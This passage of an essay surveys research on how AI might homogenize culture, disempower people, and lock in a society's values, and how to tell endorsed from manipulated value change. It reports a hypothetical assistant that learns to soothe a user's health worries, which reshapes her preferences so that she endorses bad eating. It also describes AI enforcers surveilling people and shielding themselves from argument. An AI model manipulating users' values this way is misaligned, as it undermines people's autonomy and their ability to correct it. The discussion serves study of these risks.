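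The model also assumes that an assistant draws only on what it remembers about its user, whereas real assistants also offer arguments and information from elsewhere. And the default settings make the assistant's influence twice as strong as that of everything else the user learns from the world. Nobody has measured either influence, but that ratio seems too high given how little effect eight weeks of hidden persuasion had in the study by Velez and colleagues. But it may be easier to confirm what people already think than to change it.

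If developers gave all the assistants the same principles, the model predicts that users would be pulled towards those principles as well as towards their own past. Tomašev and colleagues found that this shared pull could make subcultures lose their distinct values even if people hardly influenced one another. A society could therefore become both more uniform and slower to change.

### When culture no longer depends on people

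In all of these models, AI changes a society by influencing what people think. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another route, which starts with AI taking over people's work. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well mainly because they couldn't function without them. As AI replaces people, the pressure to serve them weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

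An idea has always needed people to believe it and pass it on, so one that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. Kulveit and colleagues see this tendency as an imperfect guardrail against the most harmful ideas. If AI systems write, choose and pass on much of what a society reads and watches, an idea could spread because it suits those systems, regardless of its effect on people.

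A small example of culture spreading without human hosts began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example is only partial, because Sydney did little harm and people made the character famous.

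Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate their citizens and listen to them. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as evidence of what happens when a government needs its people less. These states have less reason to listen to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government depends less on its people. But Norway still taxes and employs its people, and with strong AI it might not need to.

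Miriam's pride in honest work shows how this could affect values. Bookkeepers who cheat lose clients, so her trade rewarded honesty and her teachers had a practical reason to praise it. Once machines keep the books, people could go on praising honest work for a generation or two, but much less would depend on it, so the value could fade without anyone arguing against it.

Trying to fix one part of this process could make another worse. If machines took most jobs, a government could tax the companies that owned them and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on a government that no longer relied on their work or taxes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual conversations with AI could also contribute to this process. If people who hand their judgement over to AI get more done, they will outcompete people who don't, and more of a society's important work could come to reflect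 values that the people doing it don't hold.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has progressed quickly since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, which weakens this objection. It's harder to answer the point that the guardrail against harmful ideas always worked slowly. Slavery and foot-binding lasted for centuries in societies that prospered. If a harmful idea takes generations to ruin the people who hold it, losing that protection should make little difference in the first ten years. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also speed up cultural change, so that harmful ideas would spread before people learned to resist them. That could happen much sooner, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

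Customers and voters also exert pressure. As long as people have money to spend, companies will compete to please them, and culture will still have to appeal to human beings. This is only partly reassuring, since people will pay for things they later regret. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never notice what they have lost, because culture shapes the preferences they use to judge it. But then contentment like Miriam's would not be evidence either way, which makes the theory difficult to test.

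### Does using AI narrow the range of ideas?

If contact with AI is making people more alike, the ideas they write down should be getting more similar. This is easier to measure than values, and experiments have found some narrowing. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small but consistent loss of variety. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a loss of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger in tasks that limited what people could come up with.

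*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The ideas of those who worked without AI were entirely different from one another, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others. Each person's own ideas were about as varied as they would have been with a tool that didn't use AI. The overlap arose because everyone was drawing on the same source, which suggests that using a mixture of models would help, though perhaps not enough. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), all three families of models produced less variety than every group of people they were compared with.

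The evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before Australians got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to estimate the tool's effect. AI probably wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had the tool. Petitions became 23% more similar to one another on average, although each one used a more varied vocabulary. They were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

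Some of that increase may come from how the researchers measured similarity. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew an earlier finding that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT came out. Liu's first measure gave higher scores to longer texts, and the apparent effect disappeared when a reanalysis of six million comments compared only those of similar length. Length could also matter on Change.org, where the typical petition became 49% longer with the AI tool. Corpus and colleagues used a different measure, which may be less sensitive to length, but comparing petitions of equal length would make their result more convincing.

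Other studies have found no general narrowing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. It found that vocabulary became more varied after language models arrived, though authors shared about a tenth more of their four-word phrases than in the previous decade. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that liberal and conservative commenters moved very slightly apart after ChatGPT's release, whereas a loop that drew everyone together should have had the opposite effect.

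People's contributions may keep ideas varied. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), groups passed stories along a network and changed them as they went. AI-only networks started with the most varied stories but gradually lost variety, while networks that mixed people with AI gained it and finished with the most varied stories. If culture in general works like this, AI could widen the range of ideas as long as people keep taking part, but narrow it if they stop.

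## What could make a change in values permanent?

If culture narrowed because people stopped contributing to it, it could widen again when they resumed. The change would be permanent only if something kept them from contributing again or from wanting to.

Rulers have tried to make their subjects' values permanent before. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, tried to erase some of the other gods' names, and gave his monuments titles such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that Akhenaten might have prevented this if he could have enforced stability, and they argue that AGI would make such enforcement possible.

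### What has undone value systems so far

Rulers die, and their successors may not share their beliefs. In Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that how long a totalitarian state lasts depends mainly on succession. *When Dictators Die*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It examines all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016).

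But a regime can survive while its values change. Mao Zedong led China's Communist Party until he died in 1976. The party still governs China, but within a few years of his death it was encouraging private business. Ordinary citizens die too, and the generations that replace them may hold different values, so a society's values can change even if its government stays the same.

Institutions meant to outlive their founders mostly don't last long either. Only half of national constitutions survive for more than nineteen years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. In an article on Norway's 200-year-old constitution, The Local reported that just 14 of the about 900 constitutions ever enacted had reached 100. Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's survived because it is easy to amend. If so, it lasted partly because the values in it could be changed.

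Rivals can end a regime by force or by example. Rival powers defeated Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

New technology has changed societies' values without conquest. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds two more reasons for change: surprises such as droughts, and how little even powerful governments have seen and controlled of what went on in their countries.

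### An institution that could enforce its founders' values

Suppose the charter that Miriam's country adopts in the eleventh year becomes law worldwide, and its drafters want it to last. Finnveden and colleagues describe how the drafters could achieve this.

People who wanted to make their values permanent would start by storing a fuller record of what they meant than a written constitution provides. A constitution is short, and later readers can interpret it in ways that would have appalled the people who wrote it. An AI that understood it as they did could judge cases they had never thought of. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

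Next, they would need AI systems that were competent and wanted to enforce the charter. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A government with no serious rivals could ban other AI systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to make its own safe. The AI's values would only need to be close to those of the people who wrote the charter, since the alternative is to trust a long series of human successors. If the attempt failed, the researchers think the likely result would be rule by AI with the wrong values rather than a return to ordinary politics.

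Under the proposal, the institution would then copy everything. Suppose it has ten storage sites, each with a 1% chance of burning down in any year, and rebuilds lost sites from the surviving copies every January. If the fires are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. The serious danger is something that hits every site at once, such as a war, sabotage or a shared software flaw.

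Natural disasters could do this too, but very rarely. Toby Ord put the natural risk to humanity's survival at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the risk over a million years would be about 63%, but Finnveden and colleagues expect a civilisation run by AI to be much hardier. The worst asteroid impacts and eruptions kill mainly by filling the sky with dust for years, and machines could run on nuclear power until it cleared.

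The hardest part is making sure the enforcers keep their original values. They must keep learning to be useful, and in a mind like a human's, learning can change values. The institution could therefore keep an untouched copy of the original AI, start it up for important cases, and compare its judgement with that of the experienced systems. It could also reset those systems often and have others supervise them.

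Random drift would be easy to correct by having copies of the AI vote. If each of eleven copies had a 10% chance of misjudging a case, independently of the others, a majority would get it wrong in only about one case in 3,400. But voting can't help if every copy is persuaded by the same argument. Suppose the charter protects family life, and a century later most children are growing up with AI carers. The enforcers have decided that a child and its carer count as a family. A fresh copy of the original AI can't judge that decision until it has learned the history of that century, and its verdict may depend on who summarized the history for it.

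Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies of an AI system different summaries and treating disagreement among them as a warning of drift. They also suggest asking whether a less informed copy would reject the new view after hearing a fair account of it. Neither test can always distinguish drift from a sensible response to new information, and they acknowledge that whether a change counts as drift depends on what the goal was. An institution that feared drift enough could keep its AI systems from encountering arguments that might cause it.

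Finally, the institution would have to stop people from overthrowing it. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person, which might be feasible if AI systems far outnumbered people. But it might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for an uninhabited part of space. People could still complain, and even vote if the charter allowed it.

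The researchers consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They are most confident that stability is feasible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think a society could more likely than not be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a chance of at least 20% a fairly robust estimate. These are estimates of whether people who wanted such stability could achieve it, not of how likely anyone is to try.

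### How the other sources of change could weaken

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds several mechanisms that don't depend on an AI-enforced charter, including very long life. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Better medicine might also stop people from ageing, though this would matter less if dictators still lost power in other ways. The futurist Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only four more years.

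Long life would not make anyone's values permanent either. The Dutch survey described earlier implied a stability of roughly 0.8 over twelve years. If change kept accumulating at that rate, stability over 120 years would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, and a ruler's values at 160 would be a poor predictor of their values at 280. This probably underestimates stability, since many people return to a baseline, but values would still be unlikely to stay the same for a thousand years by chance.

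If people could edit their own minds precisely, some, including rulers, might choose to make a conviction permanent. MacAskill gives the examples of a religious zealot who chooses unshakeable certainty and a party loyalist who wants to prove their devotion. If the edit also made them want to keep the conviction, that desire would protect it from later change. People with moderate views might do the same under social pressure, for instance to show that they could never become racist. At forty, Miriam might well have made her love for her children permanent, and few people would have blamed her.

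People could also design their successors. In the imaginary country described earlier, approval of something rose from 20% to 80% over sixty years because each new group of 18-year-olds differed from its elders. If parents had chosen their children's opinions to match their own, approval would have stayed at 20% for ever. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AI systems, whose goals their makers would choose. Future dictators might then need no secret police, because everyone would sincerely support them. Even without a dictator, a society that passed on its moral views perfectly could lose one of the main ways those views improve.

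New inventions would stop disrupting societies if nothing important were left to invent. Researchers call this point technological maturity. Nobody knows how far away it is, though the pace of change could slow well before then. Advanced AI should also help governments forecast floods, epidemics and the results of their own policies, so fewer would lose power because of something they failed to foresee.

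Rivals are harder to remove. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that Finnveden and colleagues assume a large majority of the world's military and economic powers would agree to set up their institution, and finds it utopian to expect this of great powers under the stress of climate change. That is a fair criticism of their route, but MacAskill suggests others. AI could speed up research so much that a country with a small lead soon became far stronger than everyone else. Two rivals could also sign a treaty and build their military AI to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure they would comply.

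A balance of power could also last if defence became permanently easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found a way past them. MacAskill thinks star systems might be so hard to conquer that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. In that case, the rules for dividing up space would matter enormously, and people might have to write them soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. He estimates that the sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

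Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. But competition wouldn't necessarily keep values open to change. If it were fierce enough, the hardest-working and most aggressive minds might end up with most of the galaxy regardless of what anyone wanted, much as in Bostrom's scenario where only work is left.

### Lock-in escape velocity

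A government could lock in its values without a plan for the next million years, by repeatedly extending its hold on power. MacAskill imagines world leaders who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to avoid ever falling back.

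Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of collapsing in every period. Its chance of surviving *n* periods is $0.9^n$, which is 35% after ten periods, 0.5% after fifty, and closer and closer to zero after that. Now suppose that the regime uses each period to halve the risk in the next, so that the risks are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Its chance of lasting for ever is

$$(1-0.10)(1-0.05)(1-0.025)\cdots \approx 0.81.$$

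Almost all of the danger comes in the first three periods. A regime has an 83% chance of surviving them and, if it does, about a 98% chance of surviving all the later ones.

A falling risk of collapse isn't enough to make a regime permanent. If the risk were 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third and so on (10% divided by the number of the period), the regime would be certain to collapse eventually. But it would have a 47% chance of lasting a thousand periods and a 24% chance of lasting a million.

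In MacAskill's example, lock-in is possible even if the leaders never get better at surviving each stage. The stages double in length, so seventeen of them cover about 1.3 million years. With a 10% risk at every stage, the chance of surviving all seventeen is $0.9^{17}$, or about 17%. A regime that lasted 1.3 million years would meet Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in if its values also stayed the same.

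Past regimes do not seem to have become safer with age. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* describes Samuel Arbesman's analysis of 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted a risk of collapse that stayed constant with age. At that rate, only about 1% of empires would last a thousand years. *Here today, gone tomorrow?* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found the same pattern in the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911. However long an emperor had ruled, he had about an even chance of ruling for another ten years. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that states' risk of collapse rose over their first 200 years, then levelled off. That study covered 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

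Escape velocity would therefore be something new, and the case for it depends on AI making entrenchment much easier. But values can outlive regimes. Confucian ideas shaped how Chinese officials trained and governed for most of those two thousand years, through the reigns of many emperors. MacAskill suggests that the American founders might already have achieved a kind of escape velocity. If the United States wrote their liberal values into AI-enforced institutions, those values could last indefinitely, even though the founders had no means of making them permanent.

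Leaders might also begin this process for ordinary reasons. If AI compressed decades of upheaval into a year, they would need unusually stable institutions just to live out their lives safely. They might introduce mass surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and later find other uses for it. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill adds that several kinds of bad lock-in could happen gradually without anyone's grand plan, but that a short pause for reflection could lengthen in the same way.

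### Why nobody might go back

A society might never return to its old values for any of four reasons, and each of them leaves a different way back.

The simplest reason a change in values could be permanent is that nobody has the power to reverse it. Suppose the AI systems that enforce the charter control every weapon and have copies of themselves at hundreds of sites. Most people might want churches and family life back but be unable to restore them. They would have to hope for a flaw in the system or help from another civilisation.

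A change in values can last because nobody in power wants to reverse it, even though they could. A world dictator, for example, might be able to restore elections but choose not to. The change could still be undone, because rulers can change their minds. If a dictator had a 1% chance of a change of heart each year, the chance of going 500 years without one would be under 1%. Dictators who wanted their values to last would have to keep their own convictions from changing or give power to something that didn't change.

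In a third kind of case, the wish to return has disappeared. Nothing stops Miriam from praying, but she doesn't want to. If designers had made everyone in her great-grandchildren's generation content with the charter, the country could hold a free vote every year and renew the charter every time. Elections help people remove a government they dislike, so they wouldn't remove a charter that nobody disliked.

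People may also forget that they ever lived differently, which is what Akhenaten wanted when he erased the names of gods. Cheap digital storage makes it less likely that a society will lose its past by accident, but a government that controlled every archive could quickly delete the records. Even surviving records may not be enough, because someone could read every hymn Miriam used to sing and still not understand why she loved them. If anyone learned to store a copy of a mind like hers, the copy might be able to explain.

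A regime could move from one of these conditions to another. It might begin by controlling people by force, then need less force each decade as the people who remembered the old values died.

### Could any power stay stable and unchallenged?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality would do much to stabilise values. Firms, cities and nations can all outlive their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers have to keep changing it, and it decays. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* argues that software and legal systems decay because each change makes them more tangled, until further changes are too difficult. Owners can replace a bad program, and competitors can replace a bad firm, but a world government would have no competitors.

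Firms and nations change because their members do, whereas an AI institution could keep reloading the same members. Reloading would prevent turnover better than it would prevent decay. Each time the world changed, a fresh copy of the original AI would have more to learn before it could judge anything, and the institution would need more rules to apply its charter to real life. An institution could avoid these problems by stopping the world from changing, so lock-in would probably be most stable in a stagnant world.

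Hanson has since conceded part of the argument. His *Beware Competent World Govt* argues that a world government run like any existing government probably wouldn't last long. But one that used futarchy, his proposal for letting betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals, might be competent enough to survive. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep people comfortable, it might be very good at suppressing rivals.

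Hanson thinks MacAskill's account of how one power could dominate the world depends on "foom", a scenario in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. Hanson considers this unlikely. MacAskill's more recent argument requires only a country or alliance whose lead grows as its AI improves, though that also assumes very rapid progress. Hanson sees more danger in well-meaning central authorities that limit competition, including the kind MacAskill has recommended to give humanity time to reflect. The two disagree more about who would cause lock-in than about whether it could happen. Hanson also expects aliens to challenge any ruler of Earth in roughly a billion years, but a lock-in that lasted until then would still matter a great deal.

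Perhaps the best reason to doubt that values could become permanent is that a mind's values may shift as it learns. A goal refers to things in the world, and if a mind comes to understand those things differently, its goal may no longer mean what it did. An AI told to protect "persons", for example, might have to decide whether a temporary copy of someone counts as a person. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they say they can't rule out every source of drift. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about long-run risks of suffering, finds it unclear whether an advanced civilisation would ever preserve its goals, and adds that values could drift a lot before it did. The values that finally became permanent might be ones that nobody alive today holds.

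Everyone who has tried to fix a society's values permanently has failed so far, which is a reason to doubt predictions that someone will succeed. But none of them had AI that could enforce their wishes after they died, so their failures are only weak evidence about a government that did. Schliesser makes the better historical point that technology often increases variety. Writing preserved a few ideas for thousands of years, as MacAskill has said, but it also produced a great many new ones. AI might also increase variety if many different groups controlled it.

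Together, these objections make permanent lock-in look difficult but not impossible. An attempt is probably most likely to fail early, when someone has to eliminate or permanently pacify every rival before they have the tools to secure their rule.

### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. As a simplified example, suppose the future will be either wonderful or worthless, with even odds today. Variance is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the chance of the wonderful outcome. It would fall by a third if the odds moved to about 79 to 21 by 2100, in favor of either outcome. The average reduction in variance would be the same if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance that it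 changes nothing.

MacAskill attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. His view implies that decisions made by people who survive and stay in charge could settle more than a sixth of all the uncertainty about how good the future will be. The figure is a personal judgement, because there is no data on civilisations that have invented AGI. Someone who found Hanson's objections more convincing could reasonably choose a much lower number.

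### When lock-in might be good

Most people alive today would want a ban on slavery to last for ever. It is hard to imagine an argument that ought to persuade anyone to bring slavery back, so the usual reason for keeping values open, that we may be wrong, seems weaker here. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar case for permanently banning weapons that could destroy civilisation, since a single lapse could be fatal. Some stability may also be needed to stop others from locking in something terrible. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" in the book that Hanson reviewed.

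Freezing even a ban on slavery in its first version would be risky. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, except as punishment for a crime. If its drafters had appointed incorruptible AI guardians to preserve the text exactly, nobody today could remove that exception. The amendment also doesn't mention digital minds, which might one day need the same protection. A better design would let later generations strengthen the ban but never weaken it, although they might disagree about which changes strengthen it.

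Slavery is also an unusually easy case. Someone who cares about liberal democracy may think it reckless not to make it permanent, because a fascist movement might otherwise destroy it. As MacAskill points out, a fascist could make the same argument for protecting fascism from liberal democracy.

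## Which changes in values count as endorsed?

A charter that lets later generations improve its values but not corrupt them needs a way to tell improvement from corruption. The same problem arises for one person. If Miriam at forty would condemn the life she leads at fifty, but at fifty she approves of it, then whether her values have improved depends on which age she judges from. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises this puzzle about decisions such as whether to emigrate, where the choice may change the values a person would normally use to make it.

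Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, describes two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert a friend has taken him to. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts. He ends up loving jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa is also indifferent at first. She comes to love jazz after joining a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.

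Daniel and Elsa both came to love jazz, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa. Whether jazz is worth loving can't explain the difference. The four obvious alternatives are whether the person approved of the change beforehand, whether she approves of it afterwards, whether she would approve of it after ideal reflection, and whether it came about in the right way.

### Approval beforehand

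Asking in advance gives the right answer about Elsa. If someone had told her about the drugs and the pressure before her first meeting, she would presumably have stayed at home.

But people can seldom judge a value they don't have yet. Judged by Daniel's tastes on the night of that first concert, several weeks of jazz would be boring. He went ahead because he had an inkling of its value. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this a "proleptic" reason, one that rests on a value the person can only partly grasp so far, and argues that such reasons make it rational to try to acquire new values. If Daniel had felt only boredom, without the inkling, and had come to love jazz because his friend kept dragging him along, he wouldn't have approved of the change beforehand, yet hardly anyone would think it had harmed him.

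More is at stake when the change is moral. A man brought up to despise a neighbouring people won't choose to stop despising them. A rule that accepts only changes he approves in advance would protect his prejudice, and the more firmly he held it, the more the rule would protect it.

Asking people to approve the process instead of the result helps a little. The man might agree to meet his neighbours without agreeing to like them. But people agree to processes that turn out badly. Elsa may have gone to her first few meetings freely, and Ms. A agreed to take pramipexole.

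### Approval afterwards

We could count a change as endorsed if people approve of it afterwards, when they know more about it. Daniel now knows what jazz is like and remembers life without it, and he is glad he persisted. But Elsa is glad too, and the more completely the cult succeeds in changing her, the more sincerely she will approve. By this test, successful brainwashing will always count as endorsed.

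Waiting longer before asking someone whether they endorse a change in their values helps only if the effect of what changed them wears off. Most people who join cults leave within a few years, and if Elsa left, she might be furious about what the cult did to her. But if its methods worked permanently, she would approve of the change whenever anyone asked.

An AI could produce the same result without anyone intending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers have trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feels fine about it and endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by this outcome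 when she first asked for help.

Requiring approval both before and after a change would rule out what happened to Elsa and Alice. It would also rule out the prejudiced man's improvement and any other change that people can appreciate only after making it.

### Approval after ideal reflection

People can be wrong about a change both before and after it happens, so many philosophers have asked what someone would approve of if she knew all the relevant facts and could think about them calmly for as long as she liked. In 1952 Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who would know and perceive everything.

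In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. He meant this as a starting point for such an AI, not as something to govern everything afterwards.

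Ideal reflection works well for the prejudiced man, because he would know much more about his neighbours. Elsa's case is less clear. If she were fully informed, she would understand what the cult had done to her, but also how good the music was. She might condemn the cult and still value the music. Approving of a value is different from approving of how one got it, and a person reflecting under ideal conditions could do one without the other.

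The larger difficulty is that the result may depend on how the reflection is set up. Suppose opinions about jazz run from −10 (worthless) to 10 (sublime), and Daniel starts at 0. When he hears an argument for a position within 5 points of his own, he moves halfway towards it. He finds anything further away too implausible to consider. A musician argues for 4 and a critic argues for −4. If the musician speaks first, Daniel moves to 2. The critic's position is now 6 points away, so Daniel ignores it and stays at 2. If the critic speaks first, Daniel ends up at −2. Either way, he hears the same two arguments, forgets nothing and isn't lied to.

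A perfectly open-minded Daniel would not have this problem, but real people might have some version of it however long they thought. Yudkowsky's proposal partly addresses this by having the AI leave a question alone when different ways of reflecting on it lead people to different wishes. That is a sensible precaution, but it could leave the AI with very little to act on, and nobody knows how much people would agree on after long reflection.

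Someone also has to decide what counts as good conditions for thinking. Elsa might insist that nobody can judge jazz properly outside the cult. Miriam at forty would probably have wanted to pray about a hard question, and at fifty she would find that a strange way to investigate anything. Each would build her present values into the procedure meant to examine those values.

Even if everyone agreed on a procedure for ideal reflection, an AI might be unable to work out the result. People's views develop in response to discoveries and to other people's views, and small early differences can grow into large ones. An AI can't fully predict how people would respond to its own future discoveries without making those discoveries first. Ideal reflection is probably more useful as a source of smaller questions that someone could answer, such as whether Elsa would still want to stay if she saw a film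 of everything the cult had done to her.

### How the change happened

Ammann's own test is about the process of change. A change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz after any concert, whereas the cult set out to destroy Elsa's ability to turn back. The test distinguishes the two cases without requiring a judgement about how good jazz is or whether to believe the earlier or the later Elsa.

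The test would sometimes forbid changes that nearly everyone would welcome. Suppose pressing a button would make everyone in the world hate war. Ammann would generally count that as illegitimate, because the people affected would have no say in it and no way to stop it. Ammann accepts this drawback, believing that much worse things could happen if people stopped insisting on legitimacy.

One objection is that some good changes can't be interrupted safely, just as stopping halfway across a hanging bridge may put a person in more danger. Ammann grants that people can benefit from committing to a change in advance. If so, the ability to stop can't be a requirement in every case, and whether a change counts as endorsed must depend partly on whether the person made an informed choice at the start.

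Distinguishing manipulation from ordinary influence is harder. Ammann's third example is Finley, who has no particular feelings about jazz until a video platform starts recommending clips about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about it. Finley wasn't pursuing an existing interest, and the platform's owners care more about profit than about teaching people music. But Finley could have closed the app. Ammann concludes that the case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most of AI's influence on people's values will probably look more like Finley's case than Elsa's.

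Every simple test for whether a change in values counts as endorsed seems to misclassify some cases. If changing someone's brain chemistry counts as manipulation, then so does treating depression with a drug that restores a patient's interest in her friends. A test based on consent would accept the antidepressant, but it would also accept Ms. A's pramipexole, which she agreed to take on bad advice. Requiring informed consent would exclude Ms. A's case, but it would also exclude most of the ways children acquire values, because parents shape their children's values for years without asking, and the children can't leave. Ammann names parenting and education as cases the account still has to deal with.

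The test is still useful despite these problems. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and a designer can often tell which of two products leaves people freer to stop without knowing exactly where legitimate change ends. For example, an assistant that tells Miriam when its advice has been pushing her in one direction leaves her freer than one that doesn't.

### Wanting only what is possible

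Some changes in values seem defective even when nobody has manipulated anyone. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which people unknowingly stop wanting what they can't have. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning. Someone who prefers the city after living in both the city and the country won't change her mind just because a cottage becomes available, but the fox may well want the grapes again once he can reach them.

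The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to expect little, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well their lives are going. In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, almost half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen did not think the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of southern India who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but who felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum argues that governments should guarantee everyone certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not people ask for them.

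The objection that people adapt their preferences to what is possible is probably the best answer to the claim that a change counts as endorsed whenever people are content with it. But an outsider can abuse this objection by dismissing any preference as the product of a bad situation. Adapting is also often wise. If a musician loses her hearing and comes to love painting, it would be cruel to tell her that she doesn't really love it. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009.

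Miriam may have lost her pride in her work because the work was no longer available, just as the fox rejected the grapes he couldn't reach. She stopped caring about bookkeeping at about the time when nobody would pay her to do it. Elster's contrast suggests testing this by making the option available again. If a few firms asked for a human bookkeeper and her pride came back, she had probably only adapted to losing the work. If she still wasn't interested, the change was more than an adaptation, though it could still be a change for the worse. After a lock-in, this test might be impossible because nobody would be able or willing to offer her the work.

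### Preventing changes that people would endorse

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of online posts by Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A society that prevented all change would avoid every bad change, but Ammann counts this as a danger too, since it would also block the legitimate ones. Ammann made the same argument to philosophers and psychologists at a 2023 workshop, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

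Preventing a change in someone's values doesn't obviously harm them. Nobody wrongs a person by not inviting them to a concert that might have changed their tastes. Ammann argues that preventing such changes becomes wrong when it is systematic or arbitrary, because people then lose the freedom to shape their own lives. Another argument, adapted from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds even while they act on their current views.

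Ammann worries most about a mechanism that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. What people value affects what they notice. When they express a value as a number, they notice whatever the number counts and begin to overlook the rest. A university that judges students by their grades will pay less attention to curiosity and wisdom, so it is unlikely to discover that grades leave out something important.

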